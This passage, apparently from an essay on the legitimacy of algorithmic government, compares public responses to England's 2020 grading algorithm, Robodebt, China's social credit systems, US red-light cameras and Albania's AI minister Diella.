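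The grading model had lowered nearly 40% of teachers' estimates, the teachers' magazine Tes reported. Students demonstrated in London, and on 17 August the government reversed its decision and gave each student the teacher's estimate, or the model's grade if that was higher. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had promised "no U-turns" the week before, according to The Independent. In Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*, he said that he and Ofqual had tried to construct "the fairest possible model", but it had produced more serious inconsistencies than appeals could resolve.

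The protests are the clearest evidence of how people felt, and polls add little. When Tes asked school staff on Twitter, 65.9% of 1,225 respondents wanted Ofqual to drop the algorithm. But they had chosen to take part, and the algorithm had just overruled many of them. In a YouGov poll reported by The Independent, 40% of the public thought Williamson should resign and 21% thought he should stay. That question was about a minister, and some people may have disliked his change of mind more than the algorithm.

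The model's inaccuracy was an obvious reason to object, though ordinary exams are imprecise too. When Ofqual tested the model on grades from 2019, it reproduced only about 60% of them exactly. Duong points out in *How bad were Ofqual's grades* that past results at a school are only weakly related to the ability of its next group of students, and that the appeal procedure meant to protect students from such flaws was also flawed. Nobody marched, however, when Ofqual reported in 2018 that a student taking a history exam, for example, had only a little over half a chance of getting the grade that a senior examiner would have given.

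Students who sit an exam produce the evidence for their grades themselves, which gives them some of what Thibaut and Walker called process control. Students graded by the model lost that control. HEPI's *How might Ofqual have avoided this turmoil?* quotes the education expert Mary Curnock Cook, who thought that a computer model becomes a target of moral outrage when it, rather than the pupils, generates the results. The article adds that the model was too complex for anyone to explain easily why a student had missed an expected grade. People also blamed it for every disappointment, although teachers' rankings had helped determine the grades.

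Another difference is that the students could see what they had lost. A student with a disappointing exam result rarely knows that another examiner would have given a higher grade, but in 2020 many students could compare the model's grade with their teacher's estimate. The teachers' estimates, which replaced the model's grades, were also generous. The share of A-level entries that received an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38%, and there was no comparable protest against grades that were too high. This suggests that outcome favourability mattered a great deal. But many people also objected to judging a bright student by her school's past results, which she could not control, so the evidence doesn't prove that students cared only about their own grades.

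Ofqual told MPs that the public had not found the level of fairness acceptable, but that the model had still "improve[d] the level of fairness". That could be true if fairness means comparable standards across schools, though this would not have reassured a student who was ranked third in chemistry.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, lasted more than four years, while England's model lasted four days after the results came out. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, explains that the government designed Robodebt to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging.

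Australians on benefits reported their income every two weeks, but the tax office knew only what they had earned over longer periods. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed no benefits. For the other half she had no work, claimed benefits and truthfully reported earning nothing. Her income for the year was A$13,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden that amount each fortnight she was on benefits. The government could then demand money she did not owe.

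The policy expert Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later inquiry, explains in The Conversation that averaging treated people as if they earned a steady income all year. This was unlikely to be true of people without standard full-time jobs, especially students. The government claimed that the scheme would recover public money efficiently, but did not present the calculation as wise.

People could challenge a debt by sending in old payslips, asking for a review and then going to a tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases. The scheme continued despite these rulings. Each ruling applied only to the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not publish them, so other people with the same problem had no easy way to learn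 that they could win.

Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, and in 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement. It also reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records. The commission reported in 2023, and Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

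Hundreds of thousands of Australians paid, but there are better explanations for this than acceptance of the scheme. Some people probably believed the letter's claim that they owed money and thought they had made a mistake years earlier, but many of them would have refused to pay if they had known how the government calculated the debt. Others suspected an error but could not find payslips from a job they had left in 2011. Some were still on benefits, so the government could deduct the money from those. Witnesses told the inquiry about their fear when debt collectors contacted them.

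Robodebt shows that a low number of appeals can be misleading. A woman told she owed A$900 might have needed weeks to collect evidence and prepare for a tribunal, so paying could be sensible even if she was sure the debt was false. This is the "dull compulsion" that Tankebe described in research on the police, and it can make payments look like agreement.

The Royal Commission found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone. The scheme's survival therefore depended more on the people who ran it than on the people who paid. The New Daily reports evidence that bureaucrats had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Weber warned that the beliefs of a ruler's staff can matter more than those of the subjects, and this applies here, although officials may have followed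 the scheme for the sake of their careers rather than because they thought it rightful.

The inquiry received 1,099 submissions and heard 115 witnesses, but these cannot show what everyone affected believed. People with terrible experiences had more reason to come forward, and by then the scheme was widely known to be unlawful. There is also little evidence of what Australians who never received a letter thought. The governing coalition won the 2019 election while Robodebt was running, but voters had many other issues to consider.

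### China's social credit systems

Researchers have asked people in China directly about the social credit system, and the answers look like strong support. The system is a collection of schemes that reward people and companies the authorities consider trustworthy and punish those they do not. A national plan appeared in 2014, but China did not create one score for every citizen, as many people abroad believe. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, says that most local schemes mainly shared data and made little use of advanced algorithms. Officials kept lists of people to reward or punish, and someone on a blacklist could lose access to trains, hotels, loans, good schools or government jobs.

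The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 internet users in early 2018. In MERICS's *China’s social credit systems are highly popular*, she reports that 80% approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Her article on the survey, *China’s Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (2019), found the strongest approval among wealthier, better-educated and urban people.

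Respondents who approved may have been thinking of something like a loyalty card. More than 80% used a commercial scheme, most often Sesame Credit, which offered benefits such as renting things without a deposit. Only 7% knew that they were part of a local government scheme, rising to 11% among people who lived in a place that had one. Most respondents therefore had little reason to think about a blacklist that might keep them off a train.

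Kostka thinks wealthy urban people were so positive because they benefited most. This is another sign of outcome favourability, but her respondents also saw the schemes as a remedy for fraud and food scandals, which they thought existing institutions handled badly. Approval was higher among people who assumed private schemes calculated scores fairly and transparently, although the companies did not disclose their methods. In interviews, some people worried that powerful citizens would escape the rules, and one mentioned how hard it was to repair a low score after a long illness. So people cared about procedure, and many seem to have assumed it was good.

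Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao tested how people respond to learning more about social credit. In 2019 they randomly divided 750 students at three Chinese universities into four groups. One group read about social credit being used to keep order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about it being used for political repression, such as punishing someone who had criticised the government. A third read about both uses, and a control group read about neither.

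Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression lowered it by 12%, which would still leave it at about 6.6. Learning about public order did not raise support, perhaps because the students had already heard about it. Of 646 state media reports the researchers examined, only 2.8% were negative, and only one sentence in one of them mentioned possible repression. Learning about repression also had a larger effect on students who got their news only from state media.

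Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020), in *What do young Chinese think about social credit?*, found a larger change. They asked 215 mainland Chinese students about a score that would combine all kinds of behaviour and determine people's privileges. At first 53% were in favour, but this fell to 29% after the students had considered possible benefits and dangers. Students in Taiwan did not change their opinion, and those in Germany became slightly more positive. The students answered the same question twice, so some may have guessed that they were expected to reconsider, but that would not explain why only the mainland students became more negative.

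### Approval under censorship

Respondents to these surveys may hide their opinions out of fear, or they may honestly report opinions they formed without important facts. Making the surveys anonymous would help with only the first problem.

Researchers use list experiments to estimate how many people hide their views. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see those three plus a sensitive one. All respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which individuals do. When asked directly in 2020, 94% of respondents in China said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership. List experiments estimated his support at between 65% and 70%. Some earlier list experiments had found a much smaller difference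 between the two methods, or none.

If people exaggerated their approval of social credit by the same amount, the true figure would be a little over 50%, not 80%. This correction is crude, because a question about the country's leader is riskier to answer than one about credit scores. Kostka acknowledges that the political setting may have affected her results, but argues that support must be quite strong because half of her respondents approved strongly. But someone who wants to look loyal has no reason to choose moderate over strong approval. Freie Universität Berlin adds that personal interviews confirmed the positive opinions, but an interview offers less anonymity than an online form. It also reports that 18% of those surveyed had changed what they posted online and removed contacts who might harm their own rating, which means they were not speaking freely even to their friends.

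In *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2023), Guo and Kostka tried to measure caution directly. They had 4,507 people in China read about the daily life of a fictional person, Xiao Zhang. In some versions, Xiao Zhang discovered that the authorities were recording private chats and payments, or noticed that online comments kept disappearing. Participants then said what they would think in Xiao Zhang's place, and what they thought of the government's real digital practices.

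Learning about surveillance or censorship made people much more negative about Xiao Zhang's situation. Most effects on their opinions of the real government were not statistically significant, and those opinions were 4.9% more positive on average. Participants may have been afraid to criticise the government. Guo and Kostka also suggest that people may rationalise practices they have to live with. Their approval would then be sincere, but it might disappear if they had a real alternative.

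Some of the approval in the surveys is likely to be sincere. Fear probably cannot explain why the wealthy approved more than the poor, unless the wealthy were more afraid. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* describes a study by Chuncheng Liu in which Communist Party members and others with ties to the state were less supportive than other people, the opposite of what simple loyalty would predict. This may be because they faced extra scrutiny without enough power to avoid it. But the state had described the system almost entirely in favourable terms, so the approval is poor evidence that people who understood the punishments would think them rightful.

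### American traffic cameras

Rieger and colleagues also asked their students about a narrower system that uses facial recognition cameras to identify people who break traffic rules and fines them immediately. The mainland Chinese students liked this proposal best of the four in the survey. In the United States, voters in several cities have had the chance to abolish a milder version.

A typical American red-light camera photographs a car that enters a junction after the light turns red, and the city fines the car's registered owner. In many programmes a police officer reviews the pictures first, and the owner can ask for a hearing. Supporters claim that cameras are impartial and make junctions safer. People can accept a camera without trusting its judgment, because it only records whether the car crossed the line on red.

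Houston began using red-light cameras in 2006, and in November 2010 about 53% of voters chose to end the programme. After a judge ruled the referendum invalid, the city briefly switched the cameras back on, but the council ended the programme for good in 2011. In 2014 about three-quarters of Cleveland voters supported a ban on camera fines unless a police officer was there to issue the ticket in person. About two-thirds of Tucson voters rejected cameras the following year. But voters in East Cleveland, a separate and much poorer city, chose to keep their cameras in 2011 after city leaders warned of layoffs if the revenue was lost.

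These votes are unusually good evidence because they were secret and voters had to live with the consequences at the junctions. Polls can give a different result. In a 2011 telephone survey of fourteen large cities with long-running camera programmes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that about two-thirds of drivers supported red-light cameras. The institute favours cameras, but the difference between its poll and the votes probably has more to do with where the votes were held. Opponents usually had to collect signatures to get a referendum, so votes took place where opposition was already organised. Drivers who had paid a fine were also more likely to vote.

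Opponents in that survey mainly said that cameras make mistakes and that cities use them to raise money. Baltimore shut down its speed cameras in 2013 after journalists found that the city had fined drivers who were not speeding, including one whose car was standing still. The city started a new programme in 2017. The return of the cameras looks more like an ordinary government department recovering from a scandal than the collapse Weber expected of charismatic authority after such failures.

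Concern about revenue is instead about the motives of the people responsible for the cameras. A camera can be right about every car and still have been installed for a bad reason, such as to raise money from fines at a junction where the yellow light is too short. The safety benefits are also disputed. The economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher studied accidents in Houston before and after the referendum. They found that cameras reduced side-on collisions but increased other accidents, such as rear-end collisions caused by sudden braking. They found no evidence that cameras reduced the total number of accidents.

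Voters may have supported Cleveland's measure because they wanted a human involved, since an officer who stops a driver can listen to her explanation and let her go. They may also have simply wanted fewer fines, because the requirement made cameras nearly useless. In Miller and Keiser's experiment, Black participants preferred a camera to an unrepresentative police force. About half of Cleveland's residents are Black, but distrust of the police did not keep voters there from restricting the cameras. The experiment offered only those two options, whereas Cleveland's voters could choose less enforcement altogether.

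### Albania's AI minister

None of these systems had a reputation for moral excellence, but in September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, claimed something close to it for Diella, an AI system he presented as a member of his cabinet. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Diella would oversee all public contracts. Rama said it would be immune to bribes, threats and favouritism, and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

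Diella had started in January 2025 as a chatbot for government services. As a minister, it had the face and voice of a woman in traditional Albanian dress. On 18 September the government played a speech by the avatar in parliament. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports the avatar's claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". DW quotes another line: "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function." Estlund would object that doing a job well does not give anyone the right to it. The opposition responded to the speech by shouting and banging on desks, and the session ended within minutes.

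AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes a decree of 19 September in which Rama "assumes responsibility" for setting up and running the virtual ministry, and concludes that Diella was not really part of the government. Rama was therefore answerable for a system that was supposed to make his own government honest.

Diella's first year went badly. In February, Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reported that the actor Anila Bisha was suing the government, saying she had never agreed to let it use her face and voice for the minister. A more serious problem involved the National Agency for the Information Society, which had built Diella. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors accused senior agency officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group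 and taking kickbacks. Jakes described the accusations against the agency's leaders for the *New York Times* in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*. In September, as Diella completed its first year, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony that the agency behind a minister meant to fight corruption was itself under investigation for alleged bid-rigging.

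Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that Rama was still defending the project at the United Nations on 25 September 2026, as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. This is a more modest claim than tenders without any corruption. On 17 November, according to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026), Diella appeared in a video to present a reform that would centralise public purchasing. The video is not evidence that Diella awards contracts, and in August IntelliNews still described monitoring purchases and evaluating tenders as tasks Diella would eventually help with.

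The accusations show why an impartial machine may not be enough, though they are not evidence that the software favoured a bidder. Software that cannot be bribed will still favour the wrong company if a corrupt official changes the data or writes the requirements so that only one bidder can meet them. An Albanian who believed everything Rama said about the avatar could reasonably distrust its contracts if she distrusted the people who built it.

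The reaction to Diella is weak evidence about public acceptance. The uproar in parliament came from politicians who already opposed Rama and disputed his election, and Bisha's lawsuit is about her own image. Neither shows what most Albanians think. A losing bidder accepting Diella's decision without complaint would be better evidence, but Diella has not yet made a decision.

### What people were responding to

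Accuracy alone did not determine whether people accepted a system. Red-light cameras are usually right about whether a car crossed on red, yet voters removed many of them. Robodebt was badly wrong about many people and stayed in use for years. Few Chinese respondents could have known how accurate social credit decisions were, yet most approved. Errors affected acceptance when people could see them, as students did in England and newspaper readers did in Baltimore. A system with a long public record of being right might be more widely accepted, but none of the five had one.

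The pattern fits better with the explanation that people approve of systems that benefit them. In China, approval was highest among people who received the most benefits, and in England the anger faded when the government replaced low grades with higher ones. Voters who rejected cameras also freed themselves from fines. But someone who loses because of an unfair procedure can object to both the procedure and the loss, and her complaint alone does not show which matters more. Students in England, for example, might have accepted low grades from an exam. Many Robodebt victims were assigned debts only because the method was wrong, so it makes little sense to ask whether they objected to the method or to the debt.

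Whether people could spot an error and see that others shared it may have mattered even more. English students all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with a human estimate. They could tell at once that thousands of others had the same problem, and many had parents whom the government did not want to offend. Robodebt letters reached people one at a time, often people who had little money and were ashamed of being in debt, and each could think the mistake was their own. The bail algorithm would be more like Robodebt, because defendants would learn their results separately, in a cell, and would attract little sympathy.

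Ignorance can therefore sustain a system either by producing approval, as it apparently did in China, or by preventing people who disapprove from finding one another. Only the approval resembles perceived legitimacy, and new information can undermine it. But in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, students who learned about repression only became less enthusiastic about social credit and did not turn against it.

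Distrust of the human alternative helps explain why social credit appeals to people in China, where scandals over fraud and unsafe food are frequent. It is also the whole argument for Diella. In England, the human alternative made the grading algorithm less appealing, because it was a teacher who knew the student and usually wanted to give her a better grade. The scandal at Diella's agency suggests that governments can gain only so much from distrust of officials, because people who distrust officials may also distrust a machine that those officials built, pay for and can switch off.

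People did not always accept automated decisions that they could appeal. American drivers could usually contest a camera fine, but many still voted against the cameras. Australians could go to a tribunal, but winning there did not stop the government from using the same method on the next person. Ministers in England concluded that a better appeals process would not fix the grades, because there were too many errors to correct one by one. Appeals seem suited to occasional mistakes in a system that people otherwise support. These cases do not show that people would be content without appeals, since no country ran the same system both with and without them.

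Five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. There are as many explanations as cases, and the cases also differ in country, stakes and decade, so almost any theory could fit. They were also chosen because they are well known, and a system usually becomes well known by causing a scandal. Thousands of automated tax bills and parking fines attract no attention. Some of the people who pay them probably think the system is entitled to decide, others resent it, and most may never have thought about it. A list of famous failures would therefore make the public look more hostile to automation than it is, and a list of systems that nobody had protested against would make it look less hostile.

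The older systems were also too simple to provide much evidence about perceived wisdom. Robodebt's central step was simple division. England's model was more complicated, but it mostly gave students the grades that earlier students had received. Blacklists record what officials have decided, and traffic cameras detect cars. Few people thought that any of these systems judged better than a sensible human, so we cannot infer from their objections how they would respond to one they did think wiser. The public could be angry at Robodebt and still defer deeply to a better machine, and people could have paid for as long as they did without deferring to Robodebt at all. Diella is the only one of the five that a government presented as morally superior to human officials, and its authority has hardly been tested.
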